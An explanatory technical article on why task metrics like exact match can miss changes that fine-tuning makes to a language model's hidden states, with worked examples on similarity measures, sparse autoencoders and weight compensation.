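# Why task metrics such as exact match can miss changes that fine-tuning makes inside a language model

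## From a hidden state to an exact-match score

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time, assigning probabilities to the possible next pieces and choosing among them. After a model's first, general training, developers usually fine-tune it, which means they continue training it on a smaller set of examples to improve it at a task such as writing database queries or reasoning in Greek. To check the result, they run the model on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with reference answers, and score its answers with a task metric, a number computed only from the model's outputs. Exact match is one of the simplest and strictest task metrics. An answer scores 1 if it equals the reference string and 0 otherwise, and the benchmark score is the average.

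Fine-tuning changes a network's internal numbers, and it affects the text only through a long calculation with those numbers. Two models can differ a good deal internally and still write the same answers, or write different answers that get the same score. A researcher who tries to change a model's internals and then checks only the benchmark score may therefore see no effect. How informative that result is depends on how much of an internal change each step between the model's internals and the score preserves.

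### One item, step by step

Locascio, Narasimhan and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Generation of Regular Expressions from Natural Language with Minimal Domain Knowledge*, published a benchmark called NL-RX. It pairs 10,000 English descriptions with regular expressions, the compact patterns that programmers use to search text. Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2025), in *LLM-JEPA*, fine-tuned small language models on these pairs and printed some of the answers. One description reads "lines with a number or a character before a vowel", and the reference answer is

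`(([0-9])|(.)).*([AEIOUaeiou]).*`

The sign `.` stands for any character and `.*` for any run of characters, including none. In words, then: a digit or any other character, anything at all, a vowel, anything at all. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote

`(([0-9])|(.)).*([AEIOUaeiou]).*.*`

which has one `.*` too many.

Producing that answer starts with a tokeniser, which cuts the description into tokens, the words or fragments of words in a fixed vocabulary. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) gives the size of such a vocabulary as roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand entries. A table then supplies a vector for each token, a list of between a thousand and ten thousand numbers, and the model also incorporates the token's position.

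These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer makes two additions to the vector at every position. One comes from attention, which draws on the vectors at that position and earlier ones, and the other from a feed-forward network, which works on each position by itself:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

The vector $h_\ell$ is a hidden state, which the model computes for one token position at one layer. A model's representation of a set of inputs consists of all the hidden states it computes for them. Even for one short description of twelve tokens, a model with sixteen layers and vectors of length 2,000 produces a representation of 384,000 numbers.

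Only one of these vectors is used directly to produce the output: the hidden state at the last position after the last layer. The readout turns it into output in three steps: a final normalisation, multiplication by the unembedding matrix and the choice of a token. (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, use "readout" for only the first two steps.) Hidden states from earlier layers also contain some information about the eventual token. By adding a learned correction before the readout, Lombardo and colleagues could identify that token at about 20% of positions from the first layer's hidden states.

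Normalisation standardises the entries of the vector and rescales each by a learned factor. The unembedding matrix $W_U$ has one row for every token in the vocabulary, and the inner product of a row with the normalised hidden state is that token's logit, its raw score. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L), \qquad p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

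Softmax doesn't change the order of the candidates, so the token with the largest logit also has the largest probability. Greedy decoding always picks that token. Chat products mostly draw a token at random according to the probabilities, as Aboulalaâ explains, but greedy decoding is convenient for testing because it gives one answer per model and question. The program appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again to get the next one, repeating until the model produces a special token that marks the end.

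The regular expression above went wrong at that end token. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after the last correct `.*` the end token has a logit of 4.9, the token that opens another `.*` has 5.0, and all others are negligible. Softmax gives them 47.5% and 52.5%, so a greedy decoder continues the expression. If the end token's logit rises to 5.1, the answer stops in the right place. If it rises to 9.0, the answer is the same string, although the probability of stopping has gone from 52.5% to about 98%. The text doesn't record this margin. Software usually caches earlier hidden states, but only to save time, since it could recompute them all from the tokens.

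The two strings differ, so the item scores 0. Locascio and colleagues set aside a quarter of their pairs, 2,500 items, for testing. On a test of that size, this one answer lowers the score by 0.04 percentage points.

| Step | Kind | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Tokeniser | discrete | a list of tokens |
| Embedding table | discrete to continuous | one vector per position |
| Layers | continuous | hidden states, of which the last goes to the readout |
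| Final normalisation | continuous | the same vector, standardised |
| Unembedding matrix | continuous | one logit per vocabulary entry |
| Softmax | continuous | one probability per vocabulary entry |
| Greedy choice | continuous to discrete | one token |
| Repetition until the end token | discrete | one finished string |
| Comparison with the reference | discrete | 0 or 1 |
| Average over the benchmark | discrete, in steps of one item | one number |

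A small change in a hidden state can produce small changes in the logits and the softmax probabilities. Greedy decoding then selects the most probable token, so the change either switches that token or has no effect on the output at that step.

### What fine-tuning optimises

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers in its matrices and tables, so as to lower a quantity called the loss. For language models the standard choice is the next-token loss. At each position of a training text, it takes the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, and adds up the negative logarithms:

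$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{next}} = -\sum_t \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Developers often compute the fine-tuning loss only on the tokens that matter for the answer. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026), for instance, uses only the tokens for a response and its outcome. The model predicts each token from the true preceding text rather than its own output, which is called teacher forcing. So the loss measures prediction one token at a time and doesn't evaluate a complete generated answer.

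The training loss is also continuous, unlike exact match, so even plain next-token training can make progress that exact match does not measure. If fine-tuning raises the probability of the right token from 0.6 to 0.9, the loss at that position falls from 0.51 to 0.11, but a greedy decoder picks the same token before and after.

Some researchers add a second loss, an auxiliary objective, computed on the hidden states themselves:

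$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{next}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{hidden}}$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the extra term. In *LLM-JEPA*, this term pulls together the hidden states for a description and its regular expression. *Semantic Tube Prediction* (Huang, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) gives a general reason for adding such a term. Hidden states are continuous and tokens are discrete, so next-token training only has to bring the hidden state into the region where the right token scores highest, and doesn't determine where in that region it ends up. Strictly, this describes greedy decoding better than it describes the loss, which keeps falling as the right token's probability rises. But many hidden states may serve next-token prediction about equally well, and a second loss can select among them.

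Such a loss targets a quantity that the benchmark's scoring program never receives, since the program gets only a string. Lowering the loss can change an exact-match score only if it changes a token and that change makes a wrong answer right or a right one wrong. This does happen, though nothing in the set-up guarantees it. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) describes a model whose accuracy on a task involving sums rose from 36.3% to 73.3% after fine-tuning that used the geometry of its hidden states and no loss on its output.

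Chance also affects the score. A random seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator, and in fine-tuning it typically sets the initial values of newly added parameters and the order of the training examples. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned one model three times for reasoning in Greek, changing only the seed. On the same test, with greedy decoding, the three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point gap was larger than every effect of data or training recipe they had measured, and they had spent several weeks interpreting those effects.

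Models fine-tuned with different random seeds can get the same score and still differ. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with five seeds on each of several tasks. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy averaged 85.05% and barely varied between seeds, but two runs gave different answers to about one question in twenty on average.

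### Exact match and its relatives

Exact match needs a rule about what counts as equal. The reading-comprehension benchmark *SQuAD* (2016) accepts a prediction if it matches any of several reference answers, ignoring punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". The evaluation in *BOS Summary* (2026) also lowercases the text and collapses repeated spaces. This clean-up is part of the metric, and it suits only prose. Removing punctuation from the two regular expressions above and lowercasing them turns both into `09aeiouaeiou`, so many wrong patterns would also count as matches.

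Token F1 gives partial credit for overlap. If $P$ is the share of the predicted tokens that also occur in the reference, and $R$ the share of the reference tokens that also occur in the prediction, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

*SQuAD* gives the example of two answers, "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". If the shorter one is the prediction and the longer one is the reference, then after "the" is removed, precision $P$ is 1, recall $R$ is 1/2 and F1 is 2/3, while exact match is 0. Human answers on the SQuAD test set scored 86.8% on F1 but only 77.0% on exact match, mostly because answers differed in inessential words like these.

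Functional match counts an answer as correct if it does the same job as the reference. Locascio and colleagues scored their own benchmark this way because patterns such as `(a|b)` and `(b|a)` are equivalent but written differently. Huang and colleagues scored the same benchmark by exact match in *LLM-JEPA*. *DLLM-JEPA* (Nam, 2026) approximates functional match by trying both patterns on 200 random strings, which is simple but can miss a difference that shows only on rare strings. The counterpart for database queries is execution match, which runs both queries and compares the results. Prefix match is looser and accepts any output that begins with the reference. The regular expression with the surplus `.*` begins with the reference and matches exactly the same lines, so it scores 1 on functional match, 1 on prefix match and 0 on exact match.

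The log-likelihood of the reference dispenses with generation. The evaluator feeds the reference answer $y$ to the model after the question $x$ and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

$$\log P_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This score is continuous and can change even when no generated token does. However, in the *LLM-JEPA* experiments on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice benchmark, the model's answer is the most probable of four options, and that answer is scored only as right or wrong.

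### What a flat score may mean

Suppose a laboratory fine-tunes two copies of a model, one with a loss on hidden states and one without. The two copies end up with different hidden states but the same or nearly the same exact-match scores. This result can be interpreted in three ways.

The metric may be insensitive. In that case, the intervention has changed the model's behavior in a way that another valid test would detect, but the exact-match score stays the same because no answer switches between wrong and right, or because about as many become right as become wrong.

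Fine-tuning may change the hidden states without changing the model's behavior in any way that a reasonable test could detect. In that case, a flat score is the correct result.

Alternatively, the test may be too small. In that case, exact match does respond to the intervention, but the change is smaller than the variation from the random seed and the choice of benchmark questions, so a handful of runs is not enough to detect it.

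## What it means for a representation to change, and how the change is measured

Fine-tuning moves nearly every hidden state at least slightly. When researchers report that it changed a representation, they mean that some measure of change was large. They use several measures, and each ignores certain kinds of change, so two correct measurements of the same pair of models can give completely different results.

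### Four measures

To compare a model before and after fine-tuning, a researcher runs the same $n$ inputs through both versions and records one hidden state per input at a chosen layer, $h_i$ before and $h'_i$ after. Drift is one minus the average cosine similarity of these pairs:

$$\text{drift} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{h_i \cdot h'_i}{\lVert h_i\rVert\,\lVert h'_i\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions, so drift lies between 0 and 2. Drift ignores changes in a vector's length, so *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026), which averages drift over 1,992 samples, also reports the length of $h'_i - h_i$ as a fraction of the length of $h_i$. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations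 and How to Fix It* (2026) found drift of about 11% after ordinary fine-tuning and about 5% after self-distillation, a variant that keeps the model close to its own earlier predictions. Drift doesn't show whether the hidden states all moved together or rearranged themselves relative to one another, and the same paper uses a separate measure for this.

Linear CKA, short for centred kernel alignment, measures only the arrangement. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing neural networks. The hidden states before fine-tuning form the rows of a matrix $X$ and those after it the rows of $Y$, and the researcher subtracts from each column its average. Then

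$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. An equivalent description is easier to picture. For each version of the model, write out a table with the inner product of every pair of inputs. CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables. It ignores rotations and reflections, a shift that all hidden states share, and overall scaling.

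CKA is sensitive to stretching along a single direction, as Kornblith and colleagues intended. They proved that a measure unaffected by any invertible linear map would give all full-rank representations the same score once the vectors are at least as long as the number of inputs. With vectors of length 2,000, such a measure would be useless for comparing representations on 2,000 inputs or fewer.

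Effective rank describes one representation at a time. It starts from the singular values $\sigma_k$ of the matrix of hidden states, which measure how far the cloud of points extends along each of its main directions. *Relevant and Irrelevant* (2026) uses the common definition:

$$p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big)$$

Effective rank is 5 for a cloud of hidden states that extends equally in five directions, and 1 for a cloud that lies along one line. Rotating the cloud or scaling it uniformly does not change its effective rank. Swapping hidden states among inputs doesn't either, because reordering the rows of a matrix does not change its singular values.

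A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on frozen hidden states to predict a label, such as a word's part of speech. A linear probe computes one score per label and picks the highest, and its accuracy is the share of held-out inputs it gets right:

$$\hat y_i = \arg\max_c\,(w_c \cdot h_i + b_c), \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[\hat y_i = y_i]$$

If the researcher trains a new probe on each version of the model, an invertible linear map of the representation does not, in principle, change the probe's accuracy, because the new weights $w_c$ can undo the map. A probe trained before fine-tuning and applied afterwards keeps its original weights, so the same map can change its accuracy.

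### A rotation by 90 degrees

In a small example, a model's hidden states have only two entries, and four inputs produce the states (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The first and third inputs have the label A and the others have the label B, so a linear probe can separate the labels by checking whether the two entries add up to more than zero.

Now rotate the whole cloud by 90 degrees, which sends $(x, y)$ to $(-y, x)$. The new hidden states are (0, 3), (0, −3), (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Each is at right angles to its old self, so every cosine is 0 and drift is 1, the value for unrelated directions. For CKA the three matrices are

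$$X^\top X = \begin{pmatrix}18&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\quad Y^\top Y = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&18\end{pmatrix},\quad Y^\top X = \begin{pmatrix}0&-2\\18&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The squared entries of each add up to 328, so CKA is $328/(\sqrt{328}\sqrt{328}) = 1$, the value for no change. The singular values remain $\sqrt{18}$ and $\sqrt{2}$, with shares of 3/4 and 1/4, so effective rank stays at 1.75. A new probe again separates the labels perfectly, but the old probe gets only two of the four labels right, which is chance.

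Other simple changes to the same cloud produce other disagreements:

| Change to the four hidden states | Drift | CKA | Effective rank | Old probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1.75 | 100% |
| Rotate all by 90 degrees | 1 | 1 | 1.75 | 50% |
| Double all | 0 | 1 | 1.75 | 100% |
| Add (30, 0) to all | 0.98 | 1 | 1.75 | 50% |
| Triple the second entry of all | 0 | 0.78 | 2.00 | 100% |
| Exchange (3, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.75 | 100% |
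| Move (0, 1) to (0, 1001) | 0 | 0.07 | 1.03 | 100% |

Effective rank here is computed from centred hidden states. A new linear probe scores 100% in every row. "The representation changed" therefore has no definite meaning unless the author names the measure, and "effective rank changed" needs a formula as well. *LAYERSCOPE* (2026) computes two versions of effective rank. One uses the raw singular values. The other centres and standardises every coordinate first, then squares the singular values. Squaring alone would reduce the original cloud's effective rank from 1.75 to 1.38, but standardising as well gives 2.00. The standardised version also changes with rotation, since rotating the cloud by 45 degrees before standardising gives 1.38 again.

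The effect of a rotation on the model depends on the later layers, which, like the old probe, were fitted to the unrotated hidden states. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) points out that trained models do not tolerate arbitrary rotations of their hidden states, even though CKA between the original and rotated states is always 1. The output stays the same only if the later weights compensate for the rotation or never used the rotated directions.

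### What counts as a large value

Raw cosine similarity between hidden states is often high for reasons unrelated to fine-tuning. If the four points above lay around (30, 0) instead of the origin and rotated by 90 degrees about their own centre, they would rearrange exactly as before, but drift would be 0.003 instead of 1. The large component they share would keep the angle between each point's old and new vectors small.

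In real language models, a few dimensions can give even unrelated sentences a high cosine similarity. *Lost in State Space* (2026) compared ten unrelated sentences on topics such as cats, quantum mechanics and pizza. Their average cosine similarity was 0.9999 in the final state of Mamba, a language model that carries a running summary of the text, and about 0.99 in models of the BERT type, which are older and used mainly to classify text. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) had traced this effect to a handful of "rogue" dimensions that dominate the cosine similarity of any two tokens. A similarity of 0.96 before and after fine-tuning may therefore be lower than the similarity of two unrelated sentences in the same model, and a reader can't judge it without that baseline.

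Subtracting the average hidden state removes much of the problem. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) studied ways of adapting a model through its prompt and compared the resulting hidden states with those under the original prompt. For prompt tuning, which places trained vectors before the text, cosine similarity was 0.830 on raw hidden states and 0.473 after centring. For prefix tuning, a related method, it fell from 0.497 to 0.155. Padding, used as a placebo, had a centred similarity of 0.845. Effective rank, computed on the centred shifts in the hidden states, didn't separate the placebo from the trained methods, since it was 500 for padding and 476 to 573 for the trained methods.

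CKA can also mislead. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) sensibly uses it alongside centred cosine similarity, but treats a low CKA as "definitive evidence" that the relations between samples have changed throughout. That claim is too strong. In the last row of the table, only one of the four points moved, yet CKA fell to 0.07. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) reports the same effect in real representations, where moving a single instance brought the CKA of two identical copies almost to zero without making the classes harder to separate. It also reports the opposite error, in which CKA stayed high after researchers removed some of a representation's main directions, even though accuracy had dropped by more than 15 percent.

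CKA can also register a change that has no effect on the network's function. Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, rescaled individual neurons in image classifiers and adjusted the surrounding weights to compensate, so that the network computed exactly the same function. None of the eight standard similarity measures tested gave the value for "no change". Kornblith and colleagues rejected the measures that would have ignored the rescaling, because those measures ignore every invertible linear map. Choosing a measure therefore involves a trade-off between registering such rescalings and ignoring all invertible linear maps.

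Small samples can also inflate a metric's score. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) studied metrics of identifiability, which measure how well a representation recovers the separate factors that generated the data, such as the temperature and current in an electrical circuit. They built artificial representations from formulas instead of training them, so they knew the right score in advance. The most common metric, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), pairs each factor with the coordinate that matches it best and averages the correlations. Random noise scored 0.83 when there were half as many coordinates as samples. When there are many coordinates, some will correlate with any factor by chance, and Joshi and colleagues show that this chance score grows roughly as $\sqrt{2\log m/n}$ for $m$ coordinates and $n$ samples.

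MCC also gave a perfect 1.0 to a representation that kept only one factor out of ten, because it scores only the pairs it can form. DCI-D, which is meant to be high only if each coordinate encodes a single factor, rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 for a thoroughly mixed representation as the researchers added coordinates. $R^2$, the share of variance that a linear probe explains, correctly stayed near zero for noise but fell sharply for one nonlinear encoding that kept all the information.

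These are not measures of drift, and constructed representations may differ from learned ones. But the sample-size problem applies directly to language models. Joshi and colleagues warn that MCC can mislead when a representation has one or more coordinates per ten samples. A model with vectors of length 4,096, tested on a few hundred texts, far exceeds that ratio. They suggest computing the score of a random representation of the same size and reporting it next to the real one, which takes little compute. CKA needs similar care because, as Armenta notes, its usual estimator has an upward bias that shrinks only as the number of inputs grows.

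### What probes leave out

For years, probes were the usual way to study what fine-tuning does inside a model. In *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) objected that a classifier probe treats the representation as a black box. Its accuracy indicates how well the hidden states support a task, but not how their geometry changed. They therefore combined ordinary probes with a geometric method that sorts the hidden states into non-overlapping clusters, each containing only one label. If there are as many clusters as labels, a simple linear classifier can separate the labels. A larger number of clusters means that the labels are entangled.

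In the smallest BERT model, fine-tuning for part-of-speech tagging reduced the number of clusters in the last layer from 3,936 to 20, while the accuracy of a newly trained probe rose only from 90.76% to 91.67%. Accuracy alone would not have revealed how much simpler the representation had become. The probe is still needed, because the cluster count doesn't show how much accuracy improves. On a question-classification task, the count fell much less, from 399 to 51, but accuracy rose from 68.12% to 84.04%. On the task of labelling the roles of prepositions, the count stayed at 46 while accuracy rose by about two points.

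This is partly because the probes were two-layer neural networks, which can draw curved boundaries around scattered clusters. They therefore worked almost as well on the complicated arrangement as on the simple one.

In the larger BERT-base, the labels for four of the five tasks were linearly separable before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning still pushed the clusters further apart. Zhou and Srikumar also compared the distances between clusters before and after fine-tuning. The correlation stayed above 0.5 even in the higher layers, and they concluded that fine-tuning largely preserves the original arrangement. That conclusion seems too strong, because a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variance.

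Some later work passes hidden states from intermediate layers through the model's own output head instead of training a classifier. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) does this and notes that the result reflects how well the task's output can be recovered at each layer. It uses CKA separately to measure how far the geometry changed.

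### Fine-tuning through a sparse autoencoder

The choice of measure matters a great deal in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, May 2026). Chopra fine-tuned four separate copies of Gemma 3 1B IT, a small Google model with 26 layers and hidden states of length 1,152. The first copy was trained on MultiNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the second on school mathematics problems from GSM8K, the third on harmful requests to refuse from WildJailbreak, and the fourth on examples of calling software tools. The first three had 2,000 training examples each and the fourth had 50. Chopra ran held-out texts through the model before and after fine-tuning and compared the hidden states at layers 7, 13 and 22, using cosine similarity averaged over all token positions.

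Chopra then passed the same hidden states through sparse autoencoders that Google had trained on the original model. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few items from a very large dictionary. Its encoder computes a score for each item and keeps the score only if it exceeds a learned threshold $\tau_i$:

$$a = (h - b_{\text{dec}})W_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad z_i = \begin{cases} a_i & \text{if } a_i > \tau_i\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

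The numbers $z_i$ are the latents, and an item is active when its $z_i$ is positive. The decoder reconstructs the hidden state as $\hat h = zW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$. Training penalises reconstruction errors and the number or size of active latents. After training, many latents correspond to something a person can describe, such as legal disclaimers or bullet points. The largest dictionary in the study has 262,144 items. Chopra kept the autoencoders frozen, so the dictionary was the same before and after fine-tuning.

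The table shows the cosine similarity at the end of training, with the largest dictionary:

| Fine-tuning data | Hidden states, layer 7 | Latents, layer 7 | Hidden states, layer 22 | Latents, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| GSM8K | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

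The hidden states' similarity never fell below 0.960, while the latents' similarity fell as low as 0.557 (0.509 according to the paper's introduction). The gap also widened during training. For MultiNLI at layer 22, the latents' similarity fell from 0.740 after 400 examples to 0.557 after 2,000, while the hidden states' similarity fell only from 0.971 to 0.960. Chopra concludes that the apparent stability of the hidden states masks a substantial change in meaning.

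To identify what had changed, Chopra extracted the main directions of the difference between old and new hidden states. For MultiNLI, a single direction accounted for 78.7% of the variance of the change in layer 7 and 32.6% in layer 22. Chopra then pushed the original hidden states a small distance along each direction and recorded which latents switched on or off. A language model sorted the affected latents into seven groups by their descriptions. Latents related to programming were the largest group in layer 22 for both MultiNLI and GSM8K, although neither task involves code.

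That part of the study rests on few latents. The 40% share of programming latents for MultiNLI is four out of ten. The method collects the ten most affected latents for every direction it flags as unusual. For safety training, it flagged three directions in layer 7 and one in layer 22, which gave 30 flipped latents in layer 7 and 10 in layer 22. Chopra concludes from these totals that safety training acts unusually early in the network. But when change is measured by cosine similarity, the latents changed more in layer 22 than in layer 7 for WildJailbreak, as they did for the other tasks.

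### Could thresholds explain the gap?

A cosine similarity of 0.96 is a bigger change than it sounds. Two vectors of equal length with that similarity are 16 degrees apart, and the difference between them is 28% as long as either one. A shift of that size could move many latents across their thresholds. In an invented example, five latents each have a threshold of 1. Their scores are 1.5, 1.05, 1.05, 0.95 and 0.95 before fine-tuning, and 1.5, 0.95, 0.95, 1.05 and 1.05 afterwards. The cosine similarity between the two sets of scores is 0.997, but it drops to 0.505 once every score below 1 is set to zero.

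Real latents do drop out in this way. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, ran texts and their paraphrases through a public autoencoder of the same thresholded type for Gemma 2 9B. Of the active latents closest to their thresholds, 61.8% switched off under paraphrase, compared with 1.5% of those farthest away. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, found that putting adjectives before a noun in Gemma 3 models typically switched off 20% to 60% of the latents that had been active on the noun, even though a yellow shovel, for example, is still a shovel. Of the lost latents that had been active in earlier layers, about 80% had scores near zero on the noun, so they had fallen below the threshold without being strongly suppressed.

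Neither experiment involved fine-tuning. There is also good reason to doubt that thresholds explain the whole gap. Cosine similarity gives large latents the most weight, and large latents rarely cross a threshold. In the paraphrase experiment, the tenth of latents farthest from their thresholds exceeded them by 16.5 on average, and the nearest tenth by 0.1. Losing small latents therefore lowers the similarity only slightly, and a fall to 0.557 would require either very many crossings or real changes in the large latents.

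The shared component of the hidden states may account for another part. The encoder subtracts a constant vector, $b_{\text{dec}}$, before it computes any scores. If that vector is close to the average hidden state, the comparison of latents is partly a comparison of centred vectors, whereas Chopra's figures for hidden states are uncentred. In the prompt-tuning experiment above, centring alone lowered the similarity from 0.830 to 0.473. A few very large entries could add to the effect, because they would keep the raw cosine high if they did not change. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found such entries in Gemma 3 1B.

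So the study shows that fine-tuning changed the latents far more than the raw cosine suggests, but not how much of this is a change in meaning. It also includes no benchmark scores, so it can't show whether the models' answers changed to a similar degree. Three more measurements would help to separate the explanations: the cosine similarity of the centred hidden states, of the scores $a$ before the threshold, and of the latents after a random shift of the same length as the one fine-tuning produced. If random shifts also lowered the latents' cosine similarity to about 0.56, the low figure would reflect the autoencoder's sensitivity more than the effect of fine-tuning.

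## Why different hidden states can produce the same tokens

A model's hidden states can change a great deal, by any of the measures in the previous section, while its text stays the same. This can happen for four reasons. Later weights may compensate for the change. The change may lie along directions to which the readout gives little or no weight. The final hidden state may move but stay in the region where the same token scores highest. Or the change may not affect the small part of the representation that a particular benchmark depends on.

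If later weights compensate exactly for a change in the hidden states, the outputs contain no trace of it, so no output metric can detect it. If the final hidden state moves but stays within the region that produces the same token, the token probabilities usually change, and a metric that uses them could detect this even when the exact-match score stays the same.

### Compensation by later weights

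The simplest network in which compensation occurs has two layers and no nonlinear steps. It multiplies an input $x$ by a matrix $W_1$ to get a hidden state, and multiplies the hidden state by $W_2$ to get the output:

$$h = W_1x, \qquad \hat y = W_2h = W_2W_1x$$

Now take any invertible matrix $Q$ of the right size, and replace $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$. Every hidden state changes from $h$ to $Qh$, but the output is

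$$\hat y' = (W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1)x = W_2W_1x = \hat y$$

This holds for every possible input, so no benchmark could reveal the difference. $Q$ can be a rotation, like the 90-degree turn in the previous section, but it can also stretch the hidden states. Tripling the second entry of every hidden state lowered CKA to 0.78 in the earlier table. If we also divide the next layer's weights for that entry by 3, the network computes the same function as before, but CKA is still 0.78.

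Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, derived the complete set of weights that solve a given task in such a network. A solution here is any pair of matrices that reaches the lowest possible squared error on the training data. Multiplying by $Q$ generates all of them only in special cases. In general, the solutions are

$$W_1 = Q\sqrt{S}V^\top + \Gamma_1P_i + \Gamma_2P_u, \qquad W_2 = U\sqrt{S}Q^{+} + \Psi + \Gamma_3(I - HH^{+})$$

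The product $USV^\top$ is the singular value decomposition of the single matrix that best maps inputs to targets. $H$ holds the hidden states for the training inputs, and a plus sign marks a pseudo-inverse. The first term of each formula performs the task. $\Gamma_1$ copies input features that are irrelevant to the task into the hidden state, and $\Psi$ cancels their effect on the output. $\Gamma_2$ acts on input directions that never occur in the training data, and $\Gamma_3$ acts on hidden directions that no training input produces. The training data do not constrain $\Gamma_2$ or $\Gamma_3$, but they can change the output for new inputs.

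Many different hidden states can produce the same outputs. On a task about the positions of items in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues chose a correct solution in which the items' hidden states formed the outline of an elephant. They also varied a network's weights at random among solutions to the task. The outputs stayed fixed, but a linear decoder trained on the initial hidden states soon stopped working.

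Extra requirements can remove most of this freedom. Among all solutions, those with the smallest sum of squared weights have the form

$$W_1 = R\sqrt{S}V^\top, \qquad W_2 = U\sqrt{S}R^\top$$

where $R$ can only rotate or reflect. The training data then determine all inner products between hidden states, so CKA between any two of these solutions is 1.

Robustness to noisy inputs doesn't impose such a limit. Noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in the inputs adds $\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\lVert W_2W_1\rVert_F^2$ to the expected loss, and this depends only on the product of the matrices, which $Q$ doesn't change. With suitably scaled noise in the weights, however, the expected loss contains $\lVert W_1X\rVert_F^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert_F^2$, where $X$ holds the training inputs, and a badly chosen $Q$ makes this sum large. Two networks with identical outputs can therefore differ in how well they tolerate noise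 in their weights. Rounding the weights to fewer digits might reveal this difference in practice.

Training reaches some solutions more often than others. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) gives an exact solution for how two-layer linear networks learn when their inputs are uncorrelated. If the initial weights are small, $Q$ stays close to a rotation. Fine-tuning starts from trained weights, so this result doesn't guarantee that it will only rotate the hidden states.

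Nonlinear networks allow fewer internal changes that leave the output exactly the same. In a network with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, one can reorder the units, or rescale them and adjust the surrounding weights to compensate, as Armenta did. One can also duplicate a unit and halve the outgoing weights of both copies. The hidden activations can change far more if only the network's final choices have to stay the same. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits. They then reshaped its activations for 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants without changing the class it assigned to any of those images. Exact match imposes a similar constraint, since it also allows the probabilities behind each choice to change.

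A transformer's weights can compensate exactly for a rotation of its hidden states if the model uses RMSNorm, which divides a hidden state by the root mean square of its entries. A rotation doesn't change the root mean square. After merging RMSNorm's learned scaling factors into the neighbouring matrices, one can rotate everything that the embedding table and the layers write into the hidden state, and apply the inverse rotation wherever a layer or the unembedding matrix reads from it, without changing the model's output. The weights generally can't compensate exactly for a stretch, because it changes the root mean square by a different factor for each input. In fine-tuning, the later weights can compensate only if they are trained, so they can't when a developer freezes everything except the early layers.

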